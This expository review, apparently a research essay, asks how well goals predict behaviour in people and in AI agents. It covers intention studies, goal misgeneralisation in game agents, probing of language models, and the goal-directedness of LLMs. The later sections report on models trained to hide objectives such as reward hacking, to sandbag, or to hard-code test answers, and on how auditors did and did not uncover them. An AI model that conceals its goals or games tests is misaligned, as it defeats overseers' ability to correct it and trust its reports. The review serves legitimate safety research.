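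Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that significantly strengthened their intentions. Compared with the control groups, the treated groups' intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations, and their behaviour changed by 0.36. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person scored higher than about 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour.

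Some of that change in behaviour may have had causes other than intentions. In 15 further experiments, according to Conner and Norman, the treatment had almost no effect on intentions but had an effect of 0.20 on behaviour, perhaps because it made people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.57. The evidence that intentions cause behaviour is good, but the size of their effect is uncertain.

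Later reviews found an effect in the same direction, but their estimates of its size differ. One, covering 11 experiments on physical activity, found that a change of 0.45 in intentions went with a change of only 0.15 in behaviour. McDermott's review of 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating found changes of 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behaviour. All these reviews selected experiments in which intentions had changed, so they don't measure how often attempts to change intentions succeed.

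Forecasters should expect people to make only part of the change that a new intention implies. They should expect even less as time passes, because Webb and Sheeran found larger effects in studies that followed people for up to 11.5 weeks than in longer studies.

### Stale popcorn

Habit is one reason people don't do what their goals suggest. David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues tested this by giving cinema audiences free popcorn that was either fresh or a week old. People who rarely ate popcorn at the cinema ate less of the stale kind. Those with a strong habit of eating it there ate about as much stale popcorn as fresh, even though they disliked it. People with the same habit ate less stale popcorn than fresh when they watched music videos in a meeting room.

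The design resembles Dickinson's test of whether rats press a lever out of habit. Asking regular popcorn eaters what they usually did would have predicted their behavior in the cinema better than asking what they wanted, but the reverse was true in the meeting room.

Conner and Norman report that, in reviews of many experiments, changing people's intentions had less effect on behaviour when people did the same thing often and in the same surroundings, which are conditions that favour habit. Changing their attitudes likewise had less effect on frequent behaviour, such as diet, than on occasional behaviour, such as cancer screening. People who are screened once every few years have little chance to form a habit of it.

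### The situation and the other goals in it

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel argued that his fellow psychologists had overrated how well personality predicts behaviour. He found that measures of personality seldom correlated much above 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation, and that the same person often behaved quite differently across situations.

Skimina and colleagues accept much of this for values. They distinguish what matters to someone in general from what matters to her at a given moment. A person who cares about helping others does not help on every occasion, but she is quicker to notice when somebody needs help. In a second study, they contacted 374 people seven times a day for a week and asked each person what she had just been doing and how important nine values had been to her at the time. People linked the values to their activities in ways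 that made sense. However, they rated the values after acting, so their answers could not have been used as forecasts.

A person's situation also affects how hard a goal is to achieve. Conner and Norman note that intentions about health predict behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances. This is probably because the same goal takes them more time and effort, or depends on money and opportunities they don't have. Two women may be equally determined to exercise, but the one who works nights and has no safe place to run will probably exercise less.

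This is a limit of the surveys as well as of goals as predictors. In Dennett's method, the observer combines a person's desires with her beliefs and circumstances, but most of these studies measure only the desire or the intention. An observer who knew about the night shifts would predict both women's behavior better without changing his view of what either wanted. The correlations probably understate how accurately a well-informed friend could predict behavior, though they don't show by how much.

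Other goals can also keep people from doing what they intend. Someone who intends to go running on Tuesday may also have promised to collect her nephew from school. In the review of physical activity, conflict between goals weakened the link between intention and behaviour in six of nine tests. A study of eight precautions against Covid-19, such as wearing a mask in public, helps explain why strong intentions predict behaviour better than weak ones. Over two months, strong intentions were more stable, took priority over other goals and conflicted with them less. After the researchers adjusted for stability, priority and conflict, the strength of an intention made no significant difference to how well it predicted behaviour.

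Values conflict in the same way. In the Polish data, people who cared about pleasure got drunk more often, while those who cared about obeying rules did so less often (*r* = −0.19). Many people care about both, so a forecaster who asks only about pleasure will overestimate how often they get drunk.

### Goals that people make up

A list of standard values will also miss goals nobody thought to include. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, mention a man who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park. To study goals like this, they put people in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and furniture and asked each to invent a single-player game. They collected 98 games and translated each into a short computer program that scores a record of what the player did.

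A goal written as a program can specify more than a desired end state. For example, a game may require the player to throw a ball so that it hits the wall *and then* comes back to her, so a ball that never left her hands would not count. The programs also show which parts the games have in common. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures, ignoring which object each one involved. The five most common accounted for almost half of all occurrences, but 63 appeared only once.

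An observer could predict the kind of game fairly well but the details badly. Players mostly threw balls and stacked blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls or throwing the laptop. But someone who had listed the likely goals beforehand would have missed many of the actual ones. Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour need such a list and cannot find a goal that is not on it.

A partial answer is to generate the list of possible goals by computer. Davidson and colleagues trained a scoring rule to prefer games that people had invented over scrambled versions of them, then searched for new game programs with high scores. People could not tell the computer's games from human ones when the games were similar in type to those in the collection, but on average they rated the more unusual games lower. This method can suggest goals that a person might choose, but it does not predict which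 one she will choose. The players also invented games because the researchers asked them to, so the experiment doesn't show how often people make up goals in ordinary life.

### Asking a more specific question

Psychologists who defend attitudes and values as predictors have argued that many of the weak results come from mismatched measures. In the 1970s, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein pointed out that researchers often measured a general attitude and then tried to predict one particular act with it. They recommended that both measures refer to the same action, target, setting and time. Someone who intends to get fit might swim, diet or buy a bicycle, so that intention is a poor predictor of whether they will go to the gym on Thursday.

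The averages fit this argument. General values were almost uncorrelated with most everyday acts, while attitudes towards a particular behaviour correlate with it at 0.30 on average, and intentions to do it at 0.42. In one meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, people's views on whether an activity was pleasant correlated with their behaviour at 0.30, but their views on whether it was good for them correlated at only 0.19. Asking a friend whether he enjoys running is therefore a better way to forecast whether he will keep doing it than asking whether he thinks it is good for him.

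Asking people specific questions about their intentions is a good way to forecast what they will do, but accurate answers are weak evidence that an observer could have worked out their behaviour from what they want. Someone who says she will go to the gym on Thursday has already considered her shifts, other plans and habits, and worked out what she is likely to do. The observer only has to believe her. Specific questions also don't help when she has made no plan.

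### Averaging many acts

The other defence is that a single act is a poor measure of how someone behaves. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that what people did and felt on one day was a poor guide to another day, but averages over many days were much more stable. The chance events that affect each day tend to cancel out over a long period.

A short calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose a value correlates at 0.15 with each of a set of acts, and the acts correlate at 0.1 with one another. The correlation between the value and the average of *k* acts is

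0.15 × √*k* / √(1 + 0.1(*k* − 1)).

For ten acts this comes to 0.34, more than twice the figure for one act. It cannot exceed 0.47 however many acts the observer adds, because the acts also share causes unrelated to the value.

Skimina and colleagues found a similar improvement. When they combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlations averaged 0.32 and ranged from 0.25 to 0.45. But they picked the ten acts using the same people's answers, which inflates the correlations. Even if none of the 209 acts were really related to a value, the best ten would each correlate with it at around 0.09 by luck in a sample of this size. Combined, they would reach about 0.28 if the acts were unrelated to one another. Everyday acts are often related, which lowers that figure. The 0.45 for tradition is far too high to be luck, but the lower correlations need to be checked with new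 people.

Averaging over many occasions helps predict how often someone will go to church this year, but it helps much less in predicting whether she will go this Sunday.

### How people read a goal from a path

People rely heavily on goals to predict behaviour, even though goals predict it only loosely, partly because we reason about goals in an orderly way. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) reproduced this reasoning with a computer model in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*. They showed 16 people a film of a dot moving through a simple maze with three possible goals, stopped it partway, and asked them to rate how likely each goal was.

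In the model, the dot usually takes an efficient route but sometimes makes mistakes. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the path is proportional to the probability of the path given that goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was at the start. Suppose a wall with a gap stands between the dot and its possible goals, A and B, and the quickest way to B is through the gap, but the dot goes round the wall. If a dot heading for A would do that 80% of the time and a dot heading for B 40% of the time, and the two goals were equally likely at first, A is now twice as likely as B. The viewers' ratings in cases like this were close to two to one.

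A version of the model in which the dot occasionally changed its goal matched the viewers' ratings with a correlation of 0.97, against 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. A much cruder rule, that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards, reached 0.96. It did worse mainly where the latest step was ambiguous but the earlier path was not. In another experiment, 23 people watched a dot make the same detour from several starting points and then predicted its route from a new one. They expected it to make the detour again, and a version of the model that allowed for a stop along the way made similar predictions (*r* = 0.96).

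These correlations are far higher than any in the surveys, but Baker and colleagues tested how observers infer goals, not how well goals forecast real conduct. The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the dots had no real goals and there was no correct answer for the new routes. People who expect others to pursue their goals efficiently will agree with one another, and with the model, even when the person they are watching is acting from habit. For example, they might reasonably conclude that a regular cinema-goer who finishes a box of week-old popcorn likes it stale, when he is eating it out of habit.

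### When to trust a stated goal

A stated goal is most useful for predicting a specific action that a person has decided to take soon, when the action is within her control and she has no habit that conflicts with it. It helps if she has given the same answer twice and nothing more important is likely to come up. For something she does every day in the same place, her past behaviour is often a better guide, and asking about her goals helps mainly when her surroundings are about to change. Her general values are of some use for predicting how she will spend a year, but very little for predicting how she will spend an evening. This fits Carlsmith's view that people fall somewhere between rigid routine and flexible planning.

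Dennett's forecast about the dinner guests was easy by these standards, because the caller had just announced a specific plan and had less than an hour to change his mind. If the observer had known only that the caller valued hospitality, he could not have predicted whether anyone was coming to dinner.

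## Experiments in which the agent's assigned or trained goal is known

When a forecast about a person fails, psychologists often can't tell whether they misjudged the person's goal or the person failed to act on it. Researchers who work with artificial agents can partly avoid this problem by choosing the score that training pushes an agent to raise, or by writing a goal into its instructions. They then change the agent's surroundings to see whether that goal still predicts what it does. However, an agent can do well in training and still learn a different goal from the one the researchers intended.

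### Running past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

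Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than its training objective. An agent that has lost its skills gets stuck or dies. To separate the two cases, they used a calculation by Orseau and colleagues that estimates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. In a small grid, this probability was over 99.9% for a program that always went to where the goal used to be, and about 7% for one that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere.

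At least three goals fit everything the CoinRun agents did in training, and each predicts something different once the level changes:

| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | End wall that the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall |
| Move right | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Walks through the wall |
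| What the agents did | Ran to the end | Mostly ran past the coin | Walked through the wall |

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this situation goal-environment ambiguity. The wall test resolved the ambiguity, but more observations of the original game would not have. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, so "move right" was the best of the three predictions.

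The same test shows that a network can contain something that looks like a goal but does not choose the agent's moves. In these agents, a component called the actor chooses the moves, while another, called the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was beside the wall, and the coin made no significant difference to them. Anyone who took those estimates for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that it would stop at the wall.

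A second game shows an agent valuing a means for its own sake. The agent collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens, and only opening chests earns a reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a version of this game, compares levels with 3 keys and 10 chests to levels with 10 keys and 3 chests. When there are only 3 keys, an agent that wants only to open chests and an agent that also wants keys will both collect 3 keys and open 3 chests. When there are 10 keys, the first agent needs only 3 of them, while the second makes long detours to collect them all.

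Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally, an agent started trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying, and kept trying for the rest of the game.

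Langosco and colleagues designed these games to produce the failure, so the results don't show how often a training objective misleads a forecaster in general. Even the original CoinRun agents weren't wholly indifferent to the coin, since they missed it somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to follow it anywhere. But in a maze where agents learned to find cheese near the top right corner, they kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area in training.

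### Predicting the learned goal from the training

Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments seems to offer a rule for predicting which of the possible goals an agent will learn. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour influences such networks more than shape does.

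Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in their mazes, where shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents learned one goal and others learned two, one after the other. They then tested each agent on every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 mazes per pair.

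The agents' choices between objects they had not been trained to find were fairly orderly, although nothing in their training required them to rank these objects. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores set the probability of choosing one object over the other. With a difference of 1, the agent should choose the higher-scoring object 73% of the time, and with a difference of 2, 88% of the time. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

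This is good evidence that a ranking of outcomes can predict an artificial agent's choices. But the scores already covered the objects in the held-out pairs, so the test doesn't show how the agents would behave in a different kind of maze.

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training alone. Their method assigns a number to each of the ten colours and shapes and simulates how training would change these numbers. Training on one object raises the predicted value of another by an amount that depends on how similarly the network represents them. After they fitted the method's settings to agents with one trained goal, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that considered only the most recent goal did worse, because agents kept valuing features of their first goal even when the second goal lacked them.

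So the training objective alone was a poor guide to how these agents behaved in new mazes. Their full training history, together with data on similar agents, was much better. Brown and Young tested one type of network in one type of maze, and trained each agent only once. Large language models go through many more stages of training, with objectives that don't divide neatly into colours and shapes.

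### A language model in a grid of text

A user can give a language model a new goal by typing it, without training the model again. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to get from one square of a grid to another in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes with a single route.

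If the instruction is the model's goal, each move should lie on a shortest route. This was true of 97.3% of moves on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Every move was correct on open floors, but only 66.6% were correct in the full mazes. Only one of the four moves at each square in those mazes is correct, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. The goal predicts single moves well even where the model does worst. Predicting a whole path is much harder. If errors were independent, a forecaster who was right about 66.6% of moves would get ten in a row right less than 2% of the time.

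Arghal and colleagues also checked for the kind of failure seen in CoinRun. For example, a model that tended to move right would do worse on a mirror image of the same grid. They reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the destination, and found no significant difference in performance.

They then added a locked door and a key. The model solved all of these mazes, and 98.7% of its moves were on a shortest route. When they removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the model still reached its destination in 98.9% of runs. But it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of the moves that were not on a shortest route went towards the key.

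The key attracted the model only weakly. The 75% is a share of the few moves that were not on a shortest route, about 3% of the total, and in an open grid about half of all random moves would also bring the model closer to any given object. The attraction was clearer when Arghal and colleagues offered two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Both routes satisfied the instruction to take a shortest route, so even a weak attraction could determine which one the model took. The model reached its destination slightly less often with the key present than without it (71.4% against 75.5%), a gap that could easily be chance in 100 pairs of runs.

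Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from its training text to connect keys with progress in games. The model's instructions may be a simpler explanation. Even when there was no door, they contained a long description of keys and doors and included the emphasized line "You must pick up the key before you can open the door". Rerunning the test without that passage would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

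An agent can also make a wrong move because it is mistaken about the maze's layout. Arghal and colleagues tried hiding parts of the grid until the model came near them, but dropped this version because the model kept doubling back and walking into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much more powerful model, made the same mistakes. Someone who saw only the paths might have concluded that neither model was trying to reach the destination.

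### Maps and plans inside the model

Arghal and colleagues used probes to find out what information the model had about the maze. A probe is a small program that learns to predict a fact, such as where the destination is, from a network's activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers. The researchers recorded GPT-OSS-20B's activations just before it started to reason about a move and trained a probe to predict what was in each square of the grid.

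The probe produced a rough map. On grids 11 squares wide, it identified 75.7% of squares correctly. A simpler probe that could only add up weighted activations identified 39.1%, so the information was not stored in a simple form. The maps showed walls poorly and spread the destination over several neighbouring squares, but the probe's best guess at the position of the model or the destination was off by less than two steps on average, even on the largest grids.

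These maps might explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an imprecise internal picture of the maze rather than weak pursuit of the goal. That seems plausible, but any inaccurate map will fit some wrong moves by chance, so the figure needs a comparison with maps unrelated to the grid. Averaged over the grid sizes, 82.5% of the model's moves were right according to the decoded map and 86.9% according to the real one. An observer would therefore have predicted the moves better from the real grid, without access to the model's internals.

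Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once from its activations. It got the first move right 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model's reasoning, compared with 41.5% using those from before. Activations from before the reasoning worked better for predicting the first five moves together, but the probe got all five right only 7.3% of the time. That is about 75 times better than guessing each move at random, but random guessing is a weak baseline because people and programs crossing a grid often take several steps in the same direction.

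None of this shows that the model has an explicit goal. The position of the destination was in the prompt, so we would expect the activations to contain some trace of it. A network may also contain information that it doesn't use, just as the shaking of a car's mirror can indicate the car's speed without affecting it.

Information that a probe can read from a network does not always affect the network's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image-recognition networks that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activations that represent the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from these activations, but replacing them no longer changed the answer. In a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing features that mattered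 to both the probe and the model's output changed the output much more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by changing the network.

Arghal and colleagues made a first attempt at such a test by running the model on two versions of a grid with different correct moves and copying activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always changed it. The information that decides the move is probably spread over many layers. But replacing every layer is close to giving the model the other grid, so the result doesn't show whether any part of the model represents the destination as something to reach. Arghal and colleagues say the causal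 question remains open.

### Changing the plans of a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it no rules for predicting what a move would do and no procedure for planning.

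Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would track the direction from which the player would next enter each square, if ever, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Simple probes predicted both far better from the network's activations than similar probes did from the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes improved when the network had to stand still for five steps before moving, as they should if it was using the time to search.

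They then tried to change the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could take a short or a long route to its target. Left alone, the network took the short way. During play, Bush and colleagues added to the activations for squares on the short route the pattern that the probe read as "never", and at the start of the long route the pattern for the direction they wanted. An attempt counted as a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes. The table gives the success rates for each of the network's three layers:

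| Layer changed | Player's path | Same, control | Box's route | Same, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone could provide, because the activations predicted where the player would go and changing them redirected the player as the researchers intended. Random disturbances also sometimes pushed the network onto the long route, often enough to matter, but the real patterns worked considerably better in every case.

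In the successful cases, the network changed its route and still solved the puzzle, so the intervention changed its plan but not its goal. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the goal itself by describing part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps so that another route can replace it. The positions of the targets therefore help determine the plan, which in turn helps determine the moves. Of the systems in these experiments, this one is the most plausibly described as having an explicit goal.

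*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports an attempt to redirect a network by editing what looked like its goal. The study identified 11 sets of activations that tracked the position of a piece of cheese, and changed them to indicate another square. This made the mouse that the network controlled considerably more likely to go there, but moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it. In this experiment, the edit is better described as giving the mouse a false belief about where the cheese was than as making it stop wanting the cheese.

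### Looking for a goal that someone has hidden

All these researchers knew what they had trained or told the system to do. Auditing experiments withhold that knowledge from the people studying the system, to test whether they can discover it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective. In another 2025 experiment, investigators who could only exchange messages with models failed to find the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

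Four teams and one model are too few to give a success rate, and nobody can reuse a team once its members know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or trying to make users emotionally attached. Half the models learned their behaviour from conversations that showed it and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method.

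The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful extra tool had another model write many varied openings for the questioned model to continue as plain text, and it raised the success rate to 58.0%.

Tools for looking inside the models helped less. They raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the easiest models, but made it slightly worse on models trained harder against confessing. One reason is that the auditor could get a clue from a tool without forming the right hypothesis. In a model that cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers, one tool detected signs of competitive programming problems. The auditor responded with general questions about puzzles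 and code and never guessed that the model was cheating.

The success rate also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor identified 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models and 22.2% in the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training. In the hardest group, no tool did much better than plain conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all these models may be easier to audit than one that developed a goal during ordinary training, because the narrow training used here tends to leave clear traces.

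A successful audit can reveal behaviour that a forecaster would otherwise miss. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this by talking to them. When it used a tool that made the model write the user's messages instead of its own replies, the auditor discovered the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on the models with milder training, because the users the model invented repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor could then pose as staff from different companies and compare the responses. Without this discovery, a forecaster could have predicted the model's behaviour perfectly in thousands of conversations with other people and still been wrong about how it would respond when someone from Anthropic asked for its opinion.

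Some of the 14 behaviours, such as becoming more cheerful as a conversation goes on, are habits rather than goals. The auditor also knew that each model had a hidden behaviour, which someone examining a newly trained model would not know.

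## Language models given a task: effort and consistency

Someone who gives a language model a task usually predicts its behaviour by assuming that it is trying to do the task. If that is right, the model should succeed whenever it is able to. Its failures are harder to interpret because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a model that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. It may also have the ability and not use it, or use it only in some attempts. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how much of its ability a model uses, and whether it fails in the same way each time.

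### Comparing a model with what it could have done

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, which gives a low score to a mouse that can't see the cheese, their measure allows for ability:

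score = (actual − random) / (possible − random).

Here "actual" is the model's average result on a task, "random" is the average result of choosing actions at random, and "possible" is the best average result that the model's measured abilities allow.

Suppose random actions earn 10 points on some task, a model could earn 20 by making full use of its abilities, and it earns 17. Its score is (17 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.7. A weaker model that is able to earn only 14 points, and earns all 14, scores 1 even though it earned fewer points. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

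A forecaster can use the score to judge how far to trust the assumption that a model will do its best. Anyone who assumed the first model would do its best would have predicted 20 points, which is 3 too high.

### Building towers from blocks

It is difficult to know how well a model could have done on a task, so Everitt and colleagues chose tasks that divide into smaller ones. They tested each model on the smaller tasks separately, then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had separately.

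All the tasks involve three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The blocks exist only as text, and the model types commands to measure a block, pick it up or stack it on another. Measurements are noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height, but the instructions allow the model to take any number of them. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks.

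To find out how well a model could do at this, Everitt and colleagues asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added one of the recorded errors to each block's height, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest, and recorded the tower's true height. The average of these heights was the "possible" figure in the formula.

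In another task, the model knows the blocks' heights and has to think through the ways of dividing them into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In a third version, the model also has to build the towers, while the program replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts it with a passage from Wikipedia. The hardest version adds noisy measurements to all of this.

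Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most of them didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfalls could have been due to chance. Both scored very high on the version with random interference even though neither built the towers perfectly, so their mistakes there were about what you would expect given their abilities. The GPT-4 models were almost perfect at building towers to somebody else's design, but no better than the others when they also had to work out the design.

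The models fell short mainly in measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when estimating its height was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, taller than any block could be.

A few more measurements would have helped a lot. Suppose two blocks are 8 cm and 9 cm tall. A model that measures each block once will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each block reduces this to about 5%, and averaging nine reduces it to below 1%.

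### Why the models stopped measuring

The length of the text the models had to keep track of doesn't explain most of the shortfall. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the parts of a task one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves. Poor planning doesn't explain the shortfall well either, since, judging by the logs, the models almost always understood that they should measure the blocks first.

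A competing goal is harder to rule out. Companies may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring the same block nine times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always weigh a goal against saving energy. If models make the same trade-off, "build the tallest tower without taking too many steps" would predict these runs better than "build the tallest tower". Everitt and colleagues' score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. The score also assumes that the model tries its hardest on the smaller tasks. If the model holds back there too, the researchers will underestimate its ability and its score will be too high.

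Encouragement helped only a little. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built taller towers, and when they told it that its answer didn't matter, it built shorter ones. The effect was clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its abilities allowed. They tested this with only one model on one task.

The score would be most useful to a forecaster if a model's result on one task predicted its result on another. There is some evidence that it does, because the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Everitt and colleagues also counted how many times each model measured a single block, and tested whether it would rebuild a fallen tower. The order was similar on these tests, with some exceptions among the Gemini models. A forecaster could therefore use a model's past score to predict its result on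 a new task. If random actions earn 30 points on the new task and the model's abilities allow 50, a model that scored 0.7 before might be expected to earn 30 + 0.7 × 20 = 44. But all this evidence comes from eight models stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues think it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields to establish that the score predicts behaviour in general.

One reader of *GDM paper*, a forum post by Everitt and Shah about this work, objects that the method only suits tasks that divide cleanly into parts, and thinks the best models are already close to the maximum. The results also provide little evidence about the models people use now. Most leading models are now reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Everitt and colleagues tried some reasoning models but left them out because they often made up the program's replies instead of waiting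 for them. Levine's figures show that today's leading models can finish much longer tasks, but that could be because they are more able, make better use of their abilities, or both.

### Failing the same way or differently each time

Everitt's measure compares averages, so it doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by giving a model the same question at least 30 times and splitting its error into two parts:

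error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. Error incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so it ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes average out to zero.

Suppose three models each estimate the height of a 10 cm block four times:

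| Estimates (cm) | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

The first two models have the same error, but an observer who has seen the first model's estimates can predict its next mistake exactly. If the second model's answers come in random order, the observer can only guess whether the next one will be too high or too low.

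Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. They used multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science (the GPQA benchmark) and general knowledge (MMLU), and programming tasks from SWE-bench, in which a model must fix a fault in real software and unit tests check its work. They also asked the models questions such as whether they would object to being disconnected. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that uses the probability a model gives each answer.

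The formula gives odd results on SWE-bench, where a program either passes a unit test or fails it. If a model's programs pass a particular test in a share *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The error incoherence for that test is therefore *p*. It is 0.9 for a test that the model's programs pass in 27 runs out of 30, and 0 for one that they never pass. A model could write thirty completely different programs and still count as perfectly consistent if they all failed the test. A high bias on this benchmark means that the model reliably fails, which is much weaker evidence than it sounds that the model is pursuing some other goal.

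### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

The clearest result in *The Hot Mess of AI* is that models make less consistent errors on questions where they reason for longer or take more actions. This held for every model and kind of task tested. Difficulty might explain this result, since models reason longest about hard questions. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. Errors were considerably less consistent in the longer runs, although accuracy was about the same.

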